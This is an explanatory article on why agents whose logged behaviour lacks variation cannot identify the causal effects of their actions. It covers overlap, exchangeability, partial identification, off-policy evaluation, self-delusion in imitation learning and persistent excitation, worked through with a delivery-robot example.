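# Why agents that learn only from their own narrow behaviour cannot identify the effects of their actions

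## Policies, logs and causal effects

An agent that learns from experience, such as a robot, a recommendation system or a language model with tools, records the situations it met, the actions it took and what happened afterwards. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and reward, uses such records. Researchers in causal inference study when these records can be used to distinguish what an action changed from what merely happened after it. This is hard when an agent's behaviour barely varies, because its records contain few or no examples of the alternative actions.

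For example, a delivery robot in an office building might carry post from the loading bay to the far wing, always using the east corridor although the west corridor also leads there. A vase stands in the east corridor, and after about three trips in ten the staff find it broken and replace it. The robot may be knocking it over, or the cause may be a fire door slamming in the draught or careless cleaners.

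An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) allows a policy to be either deterministic, returning a single action, or random, returning a set of probabilities over actions. The robot has a deterministic policy of going east in every situation. A policy produces a *log*, which is a record of situations, actions and outcomes. Each line of the robot's log might hold the time of day, the route, and the state of the vase afterwards.

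Every trip has two *potential outcomes*, the state of the vase if the robot goes east and its state if the robot goes west. Both are defined whichever route the robot takes, but the log records only the outcome for the route it took. The *causal effect* of going east is the difference between the two outcomes, usually averaged over many trips. With Y = 1 for a broken vase, it is E[Y(east) − Y(west)], where E stands for the average. If the vase would also have broken on three trips in ten had the robot gone west, the effect is zero. If it would never have broken had the robot gone west, the effect is 0.3, and going east caused all the breakages.

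This already relies on *consistency*, the assumption that the outcome recorded after an eastward trip is the potential outcome for "east". Consistency fails if "east" covers different kinds of trip, such as trips with a narrow trolley and trips with a wide one. Ge and colleagues also assume that one case's action does not affect another case's outcome. That seems safe enough for the robot, since the staff replace the vase each time.

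### Identification and estimation

Data *identify* an effect when an unlimited amount of the same kind of data, together with the stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. *Estimation*, a separate task, means getting close to that value with a finite sample. A million eastward trips would be enough to estimate the breakage rate on the eastern route to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but they would include no westward trips. The core of the proof in the next section is that a building with a clumsy robot and a building with a slamming door can produce the same log.

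More data of the wrong kind can mislead, because the estimate becomes more precise without becoming more correct. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, give the example of a language model that grades other models' answers and favours long ones. If nobody has collected unbiased human grades, more grades from the same model only make a biased estimate more precise. They call the logs of language-model systems "policy-induced", meaning that an earlier policy chose the actions and no one assigned them at random. *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2022) notes that every method for evaluating a new policy from old logs is limited by the information in those logs.

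A model can predict well without identifying the effects of actions. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) studies models that infer actions from changes in what they observe, and shows that under a deterministic policy such a model can predict without using the action. Because the situation already determines the action, a function of the situation alone can reproduce the data perfectly. A model trained on the robot's log could therefore forecast breakages as accurately as possible without containing any information about routes.

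### Overlap and exchangeability

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, set out how one gets from a potential outcome, which is partly invisible, to something that can be computed from a log. Write S for the recorded situation and A for the action. The average of Y(a) over all trips is first split into averages within each situation. Within a situation, the average over all trips then gives way to the average over only those trips on which the agent took action a. Finally, consistency allows the recorded outcome to stand in for the potential one. The result is

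E[Y(a)] = Σₛ E[Y | A = a, S = s] · P(S = s).

The middle step needs two conditions. *Exchangeability* holds when the choice of action is independent of the potential outcomes, given what the log records. Trips east and trips west in the same recorded situation must be alike in everything else that affects the vase. *Overlap*, also called positivity, holds when every action being compared has a probability above zero in every relevant situation. Without overlap, some terms of the sum are averages over no cases, and for the robot's western route this is true of every term.

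According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), exchangeability and its companion assumptions give observed averages a causal meaning, while positivity determines which policies those averages can evaluate. The overlap needed therefore depends on the question. Eastward trips, for example, are enough to evaluate a policy of always going east. Zivich and colleagues note that where overlap fails in every situation, the data still identify the "natural course", the average outcome under the actions actually chosen. The robot has only this average, which is three in ten.

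Either condition can fail while the other holds. An example in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) shows both failures. A hockey player shoots if and only if healthy and close to the goal. The shot goes in if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is not healthy, which is true half the time. Suppose first that the player keeps the log and records their own health and position. The log then includes everything that influenced the decision to shoot, so exchangeability holds. But the probability of shooting is either one or zero in each recorded situation, so overlap fails everywhere.

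Suppose the coach keeps the log without knowing who is injured. Overlap holds near the goal, because half the players there shoot and half do not. Exchangeability fails, because the players who shoot are the healthy ones. Half of the close-range shots in the coach's log go in, but only a quarter would if the coach ordered every player near the goal to shoot. The robot's log would have the same problem if a dispatcher sent the robot west on busy days, when visitors are most likely to knock the vase, and nobody recorded how busy the building was. Frauen and colleagues describe this problem in systems that route queries between language models. If the harder queries go to the larger model, it looks worse in the logs than it is.

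The player's log and the coach's log differ only in one column, for health. Including that column restores exchangeability but eliminates overlap (positivity). *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) states that recording more variables may strengthen control of confounding (common causes of action and outcome) while making positivity harder to satisfy. If the policy is deterministic and the log holds everything it used, the action does not vary among cases with the same recorded values.

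Exchangeability can also hold simply because nobody in the data was treated. In a counter-example from *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2014), a patient's earlier score is zero or one with equal chance, and the later score equals the earlier score, plus one if the patient is treated. Nobody in the observed data receives treatment, so the required independence condition holds trivially. A rule that predicts a later score of zero for every treated patient also fits the data without error, even though treated patients would average 1.5. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (2024) notes that in practice, observations will not support valid causal conclusions without positivity, even where there is no confounding.

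### What an agent gains from owning its data

An agent is better placed than an onlooker to satisfy exchangeability, since the actions in the log are its own. Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning from its own experience has access to the causes of its actions, so no unrecorded common cause can link those actions to their results. They prove that if the recorded variables include the direct causes of an action, the probability of an outcome given that the agent *took* the action equals the probability given that someone *made* it take the action.

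The equality does not help where the first of these probabilities does not exist. Schulte and Poupart have in mind an agent that explores, meaning that it sometimes takes actions it does not currently think best in order to learn their effects. Overlap comes from this exploration, not from the data being the agent's own. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) makes the more guarded claim that an agent learning from its current policy estimates the effects of "the interventions specified by the policy", and the robot's policy specifies only one intervention.

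The gain in exchangeability depends on what the agent stores. If a robot steers by camera but logs only the time and the route, its log omits what the camera showed, so it knows no more about the reasons for its past actions than the coach knows about the player's. The gain is more doubtful for human decision-makers. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) cites research suggesting that people cannot observe much of what drives their own choices, whereas an engineer can log the inputs to a software policy.

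### Impossible actions and rare ones

Overlap can fail in two ways. A *structural* violation occurs when an action has probability zero in some situation, as when the robot's software contains no western route. A *practical* violation occurs when the action is possible but so rare that the sample contains few or no examples of it. More data can fix practical violations but not structural ones. Zivich and colleagues call structural violations deterministic and treat them as a problem of identification; they call practical violations stochastic and treat them as a problem of estimation.

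Suppose the robot went west once in 10,000 trips. A log of 1,000 trips would probably contain no westward trip. A much longer log would contain a few, but a standard method that weights each trip by the inverse of its action's probability would count each of them 10,000 times, so the estimate would depend on what happened to a handful of vases.

The two violations can look identical in the log. Zivich and colleagues give a table of 246 people in which all fifteen members of one subgroup took the action. This would be certain if none of them could have declined, but it would also happen about 86 per cent of the time if each had a one per cent chance of declining. Telling the cases apart requires outside knowledge of how the actions came about. Designers of an artificial agent have an advantage over epidemiologists here, since they can often read the probability directly from the policy.

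The border is not sharp. Hospitals sometimes give penicillin to allergic patients by mistake, but Zivich and colleagues still count this as a structural violation because the probability is too small to be useful. A large study does not guarantee support either. In New Zealand, only about two to three per cent of people who do not attend religious services take up monthly attendance in a given year. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance on well-being are selective* (2026) used six waves of data and 62 background variables, and concluded that these could not show what would happen if all non-attenders began to attend.

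Researchers can partly check overlap, also called positivity, against the data, but they cannot check exchangeability this way, as *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) points out. Yet *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (2023) reviewed 79 studies and found that 54 never mentioned positivity, while 25 never mentioned exchangeability. Studies using reinforcement learning left causal assumptions unmentioned more often than those using an older family of causal methods.

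### Three questions about one vase

"What does going east do to the vase?" can mean at least three things: what usually happens to the vase after the robot goes east, what would happen if the robot were made to go east, or what would have happened to the vase this morning if the robot had gone west instead. Bareinboim and colleagues call the corresponding activities seeing, doing and imagining. A driver who asks whether braking hard will avoid an accident is asking the second kind of question, and one who asks whether braking hard prevented an accident is asking the third.

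What usually follows an action can be a misleading guide to its effect. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everyone else, age strongly affects recovery, and the data omit age. For one value of the example's free parameter, none of the patients on the first treatment recover, while 25 per cent of those on the second do. Yet the first treatment would cure 40 per cent of patients if everyone received it, and the second would cure 20 per cent. The robot is worse off in one respect, because it has never gone west and so has no data on what usually follows a trip west.

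Answering the third question takes more information than answering the second, and experiments do not supply it. Suppose the robot chose its corridor by coin toss for a year and the vase broke on 30 per cent of trips by either route. The route may never have mattered, so every vase that broke would also have broken on the other route. Or each route may break the vase on different days, so every vase that broke on a trip east would have survived a trip west. The experiment cannot distinguish these two cases. Schulte and Poupart show more generally that "hindsight" questions, which take the actual outcome as given, do not reduce to conditional probabilities even for an agent that learns from its own actions.

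A side-effect penalty is a deduction from an agent's reward for changes that its task did not call for. If the penalty is calculated while the robot is still choosing a route, it depends on the answer to the second question, which is how much more likely a broken vase is if the robot goes east than if it does something else, such as nothing. Basing the penalty on the first question would penalise the robot for damage done by the draught. If a trainer instead applies the penalty after the trip, for the vase that actually broke, it depends on the answer to the third question, because the comparison is with what would have happened to that same vase if the robot had acted differently. Estimating the robot's responsibility, meaning how far the outcome depended on what the robot did, always involves the third question, because the vase has already broken.

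## Proofs for a single decision

The delivery robot always takes the east corridor, and the vase there survives seven trips in ten. No analysis of the robot's log can reveal whether going east harms the vase. We can prove this by describing two buildings in which the robot would produce the same log but its choice of route has different effects. From here on, Y = 1 means that the vase survived (a success) and Y = 0 means that it broke.

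### Two buildings with the same log

In one building, the robot's trolley knocks the vase over on three eastward trips in ten, and the vase would always survive if the robot went west. In the other, a fire door slams on three trips in ten and topples the vase, whichever corridor the robot is using. Going east instead of west lowers the vase's chance of survival by 0.3 in the first building and does not change it in the second.

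The probability of a log line with situation s, action a and outcome y is

P(s) · π(a | s) · P(y | s, a),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. The buildings agree on P(s), because the robot meets the same situations in both, and on π(a | s), because it is the same robot. For eastward trips they also agree on P(y | s, a), since the vase survives 70 per cent of the time in each. They disagree only about the outcomes of westward trips. But π(west | s) is zero, so a line with a westward trip has probability zero in either building. Every possible line is therefore equally likely in both, and so is every possible log, however long.

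An estimation method takes the log as input and returns a number. Since the logs from the two buildings have the same distribution, the method's answers do too. If it reliably returns the correct value of −0.3 in the clumsy-robot building, it returns −0.3 just as reliably in the slamming-door building, where the true effect is zero. An answer between the two values is wrong in both buildings. Any method therefore has an average error of at least 0.15 in at least one of the buildings, however many trips the log records.

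The argument extends beyond corridors and vases to any case where some action has probability zero in a situation that occurs, and the results of the other actions don't constrain the results of that one. The action's effect can then be identified only with data from another source or with assumptions that rule out one of the buildings.

Importance weighting divides by the old policy's probability of each action, so for an untried action it would have to divide by zero. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) treats a fully deterministic log as the extreme case of this problem. A statistical model fitted to the log will always return some prediction for the western route, which makes the lack of data easier to miss. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) points out that such a prediction relies on a strong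 assumption about extrapolation that nobody can verify from the data.

### Frequent actions can still lack overlap

*Exploration Scavenging* (Langford, Strehl and Wortman, 2008) studies how to evaluate a new policy for placing internet advertisements from the log of an old one. It calls the task "hopeless" if the old policy always takes one action and the new policy always takes another. It then proves that the task can be impossible even when the log contains plenty of both actions. In the example, each input is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the old policy takes the action with the same number. The table gives the rewards in two worlds.

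| Input | Action in the log | World D: reward for action 0 | World D: reward for action 1 | World D′: reward for action 0 | World D′: reward for action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both worlds, the log shows a reward of 0 after input 0 and a reward of 1 after input 1. A new policy that always does the opposite of the old one would get a reward of 0 every time in world D and 1 every time in world D′, the largest possible gap when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Yet each action appears in half of the log entries, so overlap has to be checked by counting actions within each situation rather than across the whole log.

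In *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap inside a single model. Some language models have a router that selects among many modules, called experts, for each input. Wang and colleagues constructed a model that makes correct predictions and has correct labels for its experts, but gives the same output when forced to use a different expert. A record of the router's selections is therefore not enough to identify their effects.

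Langford and colleagues prove that even a deterministic policy can produce a usable log if it takes every action often enough and chooses without regard to the current input. A robot that alternated between east and west would qualify, as long as the alternation did not line up with something that affects the vase, such as the time of day. Their bound on the error for each action shrinks with the square root of the number of times the policy took it, so four times as many westward trips roughly halve the uncertainty about going west.

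Rotating between several fixed policies can work too. If the robot's operators had switched between an east-only and a west-only version of its software, on a schedule unrelated to conditions in the building, the combined log would be as useful as one from a coin toss. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010) proves that an estimate from such a log has the same expected value as one from a single random policy that picks among the versions with equal chance. The proof assumes that none of the versions depended on the data used for the evaluation, so it doesn't cover an agent that updated itself on those same trips.

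### The range that remains

A log that does not identify an effect may still rule out some values of it. *Partial identification* means deriving the range of values compatible with the data. The robot's log fixes the survival rate for eastward trips at 0.7. The rate for westward trips is unknown but must be between 0 and 1. The effect of going east rather than west therefore lies between 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 and 0.7 − 0 = +0.7.

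The clumsy-robot building is at the lower end of this range, and the slamming-door building is at zero. The upper end corresponds to a building where opening the western door causes a draught that always topples the vase. More eastward trips would not narrow the range. Without further information, the midpoint of 0.2 is no more likely than any other value. The calculation also needs known limits on the outcome. If the outcome were a repair bill with no maximum, the range would be unlimited too.

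*Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1990) is an early statement of worst-case bounds like these. The bounds require neither overlap nor exchangeability, but for a yes-or-no outcome their range always has a width of one and always includes zero. If a share p of trips go east, the log lacks the eastward outcome for a share 1 − p of trips and the westward outcome for a share p. The width is one because these missing shares add up to one.

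The range narrows if exchangeability holds and overlap fails only in some situations. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) estimates the effect as usual where both actions occur, and elsewhere assumes the worst case and then the best case to get the two ends of the range. For an outcome between 0 and 1, the width of the range is the share of cases that lack overlap.

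Suppose the robot picks its corridor by coin toss during the day, when it makes nine-tenths of its trips, and always goes east at night. The vase survives 70 per cent of eastward trips at any hour and 90 per cent of westward trips by day. Going east therefore has an effect of −0.2 by day and between −0.3 and +0.7 at night. The overall effect is at least 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.21 and at most 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.7 = −0.11. The width of this range, 0.1, equals the share of trips made at night. Because the range excludes zero, we can tell that going east harms the vase on average, even though the robot has never gone west at night.

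This conclusion depends on the coin having picked the daytime routes. An analyst who suspected that a dispatcher had picked them could not assume exchangeability and would have to use the wider bounds, which for the same log run from −0.57 to +0.43.

Susmann and colleagues also allow an analyst to treat very rare actions as if the policy had never taken them. This widens the range but avoids relying on a handful of cases. The more common response to missing overlap is to drop the affected cases and report the effect for the rest. In this example, the analyst would report −0.2, which is correct for daytime trips but doesn't measure the effect across all trips. Khan and colleagues instead keep all the cases and narrow the range by assuming that similar situations have similar outcomes.

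### Comparing two policies

The *value* of a policy is the average outcome if the agent follows it. A log can identify the difference between two policies' values without identifying either value. Take the robot that tosses a coin by day and goes east at night, and consider replacing its policy with either "always west" or "west at night", which goes east by day. Both replacements would go west at night, an action the robot has never tried, on a tenth of trips, so the log identifies neither value. The value of "always west" is between 0.81 and 0.91, and that of "west at night" is between 0.63 and 0.73.

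The difference between the two policies' values is exactly 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.18. Both policies do the same thing at night, so the unknown night-time survival rate adds the same amount to both values and cancels out. The difference comes entirely from the daytime, where the log has data on both corridors. Subtracting one range from the other ignores this cancellation and gives only a range of 0.08 to 0.28.

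Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, states the general rule for agents that choose among software tools. If the log comes from a randomised policy and contains everything that policy used, it identifies the difference between two policies exactly when they give every untried action the same probability. Otherwise the difference has a range of width

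W = (u − l) · E[ Σₐ |π(a | s) − π₀(a | s)| ],

where the sum covers only the untried actions in each situation, π and π₀ are the two policies, and l and u are the lowest and highest possible outcomes. The proof uses the two-worlds argument again. Setting the unknown average outcomes to l or to u changes the difference but leaves the log as it was. If the robot's managers compare "always west" with "always east", the policies disagree about an untried action on a tenth of trips, so W is 0.1. This is the width that the previous calculation gave.

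Li tested the rule on public tasks in which a system must choose the right software function for a request or decline to call one. In five runs, the logging policy never tried some of the functions. Li compared a learned policy with a baseline that matched the words of the request to the functions' descriptions. In every run, the data failed to identify either policy's value or the difference between the two values. The range of possible differences averaged 0.13.

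Making the learned policy decline whenever its chosen function had no data increased the average range to 0.21. The baseline still called those functions, so declining created disagreements where the two policies had previously made the same untested choice. Li then made the learned policy copy the baseline wherever the two disagreed and either choice lacked data. This identified the difference in all five runs, but the samples were too small to show that the learned policy was better.

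A cautious decision-maker would also copy the baseline. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), which applies this idea to pre-trial risk assessment, chooses the policy with the best worst-case value. The log identifies the value of the existing policy but only a range for departures from it, so the method keeps the existing policy wherever a departure might do worse. The robot that always goes east would compare its known survival rate of 0.7 with a worst case of 0 for a departure and keep going east, so it would never collect the data that might change its decision.

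A less conservative method minimises the largest possible regret, meaning the shortfall from the best policy. If the robot goes west on a share q of trips, the shortfall is 0.3 × (1 − q) if the western route is perfectly safe and 0.7 × q if it always breaks the vase. The larger of the two is smallest at q = 0.3, so a manager using this method would send the robot west on 30 per cent of trips, which would also provide the missing data.

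### Overlap that is only apparent

Overlap can also seem to hold when it does not, because the log omits something the agent reacted to. Zhang (2026) gives a minimal example in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps of a language model's run were responsible for its result. A hidden variable Z is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The text history is always the same, the agent's action A equals Z, and the reward is always 1. The log therefore shows each action half the time after identical text, even though Z determines the action every time.

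The two worlds below both fit this log. R(1) and R(0) are the rewards that would follow from action 1 and action 0, and the effect is R(1) − R(0).

| Hidden Z | Action taken | R(1), R(0) if action 1 always works | Effect | R(1), R(0) if action 0 always works | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | +1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | −1 |
| Average | | | +1/2 | | −1/2 |

In every row the action the agent took earns a reward of 1, so both worlds match the log. They differ only in what the other action would have earned, so even the sign of the effect is unknown. Comparing average rewards would give an effect of exactly zero, with no sampling error, because every reward in the log is 1.

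For instance, a coding agent might rebuild a project before running its tests (action 1) or run them straight away (action 0). It rebuilds when it sees a warning about outdated files, but the log omits the warning. We therefore cannot tell from the log whether rebuilding is always safe and rescues the runs with outdated files, or is never needed and would have broken the projects that were up to date. If the log had included the warning, the apparent overlap would disappear, as it does for the hockey player who records their own health.

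The difficulty in this example arises when a log leaves out part of the agent's input, or when one log combines the work of agents with different information. The example does not apply to a language-model agent that picks its steps at random and logs everything it acted on. For Zhang's survey, two researchers coded 42 credit-assignment methods and found that ten explicitly address this kind of missing information. Zhang also proves that an experimenter can identify an effect by restoring the same hidden state and running each action from it, a procedure called replay.

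### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

A model trained on such a log can make another error once it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error self-delusion and illustrates it with a game. A prize is in box 1 or box 2 with equal chance, and a frog is in the other box. An expert who knows the prize's position, θ, always opens the right box. A model learns from a record of the expert's choices and their results, without seeing θ. The record has the same form as Zhang's log, because the hidden variable determines the action and the action always succeeds.

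As a predictor of the expert, the model is faultless. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert has chosen, it predicts a prize with certainty. This is right because the expert's choice is evidence of where the prize is:

P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ | a) = 1.

Now the model plays the game itself. θ is hidden from it, so it picks a box at random. If it then updates on its own choice as it would on the expert's, it predicts with certainty that whichever box it picked holds the prize, although it will find the frog half the time.

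Ortega and colleagues correct the error by treating the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a). An action that the model chose without knowing θ contains no information about θ, so the probability of θ stays where it was:

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = 1/2.

The correction depends on knowing what causes what. If someone filled the boxes after seeing which one the player had chosen, the choice would affect where the prize is, and updating on the choice would be correct.

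To arrive at one half, the corrected formula also uses the chance of a prize when the player opens the wrong box. The expert's record does not contain this number, because the expert never opened the wrong box. Ortega and colleagues could set it to zero because they knew the rules of the game. If both boxes had held a prize, the expert's record would have been identical and the supposedly deluded prediction would have been true. From the record alone, the chance of a prize for a player who picks at random could be anywhere between one half and one. Treating the action as an intervention removes a false inference about θ, but it provides no data on what the untried action does.

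The correction makes a large difference once an agent can try the actions and see the results. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert in their model picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose an imitator with no other information tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as evidence, its belief that machine 3 is the best rises from 20 to 33 per cent, because an expert's choice of machine 3 would be stronger evidence than a single loss. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the belief falls to about 8 per cent. When the imitator treated its choices as evidence, it settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of three twenty-round runs. When it treated them as interventions, it was choosing the best machine almost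 every time by the end of all three runs. These six short runs are only illustrative, but the changes in belief follow exactly from the model's probabilities.

Training a model on the results of its own actions is another way to reduce the delusion. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, trained a small model on records of experts opening a padlock with fifteen switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the other five changed from game to game and only the experts knew their settings. The model learned to predict success after its own guesses. Douglas and colleagues then trained it further on its own games, labelling each failed attempt as a failure. Their measure of delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the model's success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. The model had learned that its guesses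 often failed, but it still could not see the correct settings of the five changing switches.

The same error may explain some false statements by language models. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model with too little information to identify a paper's author guesses "Maxwell". It then treats this guess as if it came from someone who knew the author's name, and repeats the name with more confidence. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text reveals the hidden fact.

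More recent evidence suggests that training after the initial text-prediction stage changes how models process their own words. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tested a version of Llama-3.1-70B trained to follow instructions, measuring its uncertainty about each next word as it read answers to twenty prompts. It was markedly less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading those of four other models, while the base model, which had only learned to predict text, showed almost no difference. A model can treat its own words as interventions only if it can distinguish them from other people's. But greater certainty about its own text could mean either that the model is following a plan it has already settled on or that it is taking its own guesses as evidence.

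## Proofs for sequences of actions and for agents that keep learning

Suppose the robot now works in a larger building, where it turns left or right at each of twenty junctions on the way to the far wing. If it decides each turn by tossing a coin, overlap holds at every junction. But the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so any particular route has probability (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. At fifty deliveries a day, the robot would take each route about once every 57 years.

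*Coverage* extends overlap to sequences and describes how well a log represents the states and actions that another policy would reach. A *state* is the agent's situation at one step, such as the junction where the robot is standing. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes two common measures of coverage. The first is the logging policy's lowest probability of visiting any combination of state and action. It is zero if the building has a room that no policy can reach, even though nobody needs data about that room. The second avoids this problem by comparing the logging policy's visits with those of the best possible policy.

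Both measures count visits to states, not whole sequences. If the left and right turns at each junction lead to the same next junction, the robot passes every junction on every trip and takes each turn half the time. Coverage is good, although every complete route is rare. An analyst can estimate the effects of each turn separately and combine them if what happens next depends only on the junction and the turn. If a load on the trolley loosens with every sharp turn, the state has to include how loose the load is, and some of those states may be rare.

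Analysts can instead apply importance weighting to whole runs, weighting each run by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* that this weight is a product of one-step ratios, so a single step that the old policy never took makes the whole run's weight undefined. If the steps are possible but their probabilities differ, the average squared weight, which determines how noisy the estimate is, grows exponentially with the length of the run.

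This problem arises even when the policies are similar. Suppose the old policy turns left half the time and the new one 60 per cent of the time. The one-step ratio is 1.2 for a left turn and 0.8 for a right turn, so its average square is 0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.04. Over twenty junctions the average squared weight is 1.04²⁰, or about 2.2. Over a hundred it is about 51, and over two hundred about 2,550.

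### The cost of choosing the policy in advance

Xiao and colleagues ask how many runs an analyst needs if someone has to fix the logging policy before collection starts. This happens in fields such as healthcare, where the people affected may have to approve the policy first. The analyst wants a new policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. With A actions in each state, S states and H steps in a run, the number of runs needed in the worst case is at least of the order of

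A^min(S−1, H) / ε².

The proof uses a chain of states in which one wrong action ends the run. In the robot's building, one turn at each junction would lead to the next junction and the other to a car park, where the robot has to wait until its next run. The correct turn at each junction is the one the logging policy takes less often, so the policy takes it with probability at most one half. Only the correct turn at the last junction earns a reward, which is noisy and averages +2ε in one building and −2ε in another. The robot should collect the reward in the first building but avoid it in the second.

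Logs from the two buildings differ only in runs that make every turn correctly. The argument is the same as in the previous section, except that informative runs are now very rare instead of impossible. With two actions and twenty steps, at most one run in 2²⁰, or about a million, is informative. One such run is not enough, because each reward is noisy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, ε is 0.1 and the analyst accepts a 5 per cent chance of failure, the exact bound in the proof is about 21 million runs.

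An agent that can change its behaviour between runs needs far fewer of them. If it knows that the building is a chain of this kind, it needs to make each wrong turn only once, so it loses at most twenty runs this way. About seventy more runs to the end would then be enough to tell whether the average reward is +0.2 or −0.2, with the same 5 per cent chance of error. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier proofs that adaptive collection can achieve good coverage in general with a number of runs that grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of S, A and H.

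With unlimited data, the coin-tossing log would identify the better policy in the chain because it would include plenty of complete runs, so the obstacle is sample size. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for someone who knows nothing about the environment, no policy fixed in advance does better in the worst case than tossing a fair coin. If the robot favoured one turn nine times in ten at every junction, the factor of 2²⁰ would become 10²⁰ in the worst case. If it always took the same turn, no number of runs would be enough.

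The exponential bound holds even when the analyst knows that the logging policy is within 2ε of the best. Xiao and colleagues therefore criticised the tests behind much of the optimism at the time about learning from logs. Almost all the promising results came from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, a setup they considered unrealistic.

The bound is small if either the number of states or the number of steps is small. For a robot that makes twenty turns among only five places, the factor is 2⁴ = 16. If its moves always work as intended, the shortest way to any place never passes through the same place twice, so reaching it takes at most four correct turns in a row. The exponential growth also disappears if a simulator lets the analyst start the robot at any junction. Because the bound describes the worst case, it does not apply to a building where a wrong turn leads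 only to a short detour.

### An agent that always corrects in the same way

In control theory, a similar problem arises when an agent continually reacts to what it measures. Let y be the robot's distance from the centre line of a corridor, u its steering correction, and y′ its distance one step later. Suppose that

y′ = a·y + b·u + noise.

Here a is the share of the deviation that would remain without steering, and b is the effect of steering. If the robot always sets u = −k·y, substituting this into the equation gives

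y′ = (a − b·k)·y + noise.

The log therefore identifies a − bk but neither a nor b. Suppose k is 0.5 and, in the log, 0.4 of the deviation remains after each step. Then a must equal 0.4 + 0.5b, and every pair (a, b) that satisfies this equation fits the log equally well. The table gives three such pairs.

| Effect of steering, b | Share remaining without steering, a | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
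| 1 | 0.9 | Steering does most of the work |
| 0 | 0.4 | Steering does nothing, and a dip in the floor guides the robot back |
| −0.4 | 0.2 | Steering is wired backwards and slows the return |

The log contains many different steering corrections because noise keeps pushing the robot off the line. This variation does not help identify the effects of steering, since the robot always makes the same correction at a given distance from the line. In the advertising example, frequent actions lacked overlap for the same reason.

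A small random addition to the steering solves the problem. Let u = −0.5y + e, where e has an average of zero and is independent of both y and the noise. The equation becomes y′ = 0.4y + b·e + noise. Multiplying both sides by e and averaging removes the other terms, which leaves

b = E[e·y′] / E[e²].

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and e has a standard deviation of 0.1 centimetres, the standard error of b is about 10/√n after n steps. After 10,000 steps it is 0.1, small enough to distinguish the three cases in the table. If b is 1, the additions increase the variance of the robot's position by only one per cent. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, mention that control engineers use such additions and call them dithering signals. Changing k for a while would also distinguish the three cases. With k = 0.25, the share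 remaining would be 0.65, 0.4 or 0.3.

The general requirement is *persistent excitation*, which means the inputs must keep varying in enough different ways to separate the unknown effects. In this example, there must be a window length N and a number α above zero such that, for every pair c₁, c₂ with c₁² + c₂² = 1, the sum of (c₁y + c₂u)² over every stretch of N steps is at least α on average. The original policy fails because 0.5y + u is always zero, so the sum is zero whenever c₁ and c₂ are in the ratio 0.5 to 1. With the random addition, 0.5y + u equals e, which keeps varying.

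### Why learning can stop too early

Even an agent that keeps learning may stop collecting the data that would correct its current best estimate if it always acts on that estimate, a practice called *certainty equivalence* or greedy choice.

Suppose that in the original building with two corridors, the vase survives 70 per cent of eastward trips and 90 per cent of westward ones. The robot tries each corridor once, then always takes the one with the better record. The probability that the vase survives the eastward trip and breaks on the westward one is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. In that case, the recorded survival rate is zero for the western route, and the one success keeps the eastern rate above zero permanently. At least 7 per cent of such robots will therefore never go west again. Their logs keep growing, but their estimate for the western route still rests on a single trip. According to Keskin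 and Zeevi, Robbins identified this problem in 1952 and proposed scheduling experiments in advance.

Even an agent that takes the value of information into account may stop learning. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a seller who repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of prices without knowing how demand responds. The seller maximises total profit, giving less weight to later profits. Rothschild showed that the seller may never learn the true demand, even when following the optimal policy (as explained in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010).

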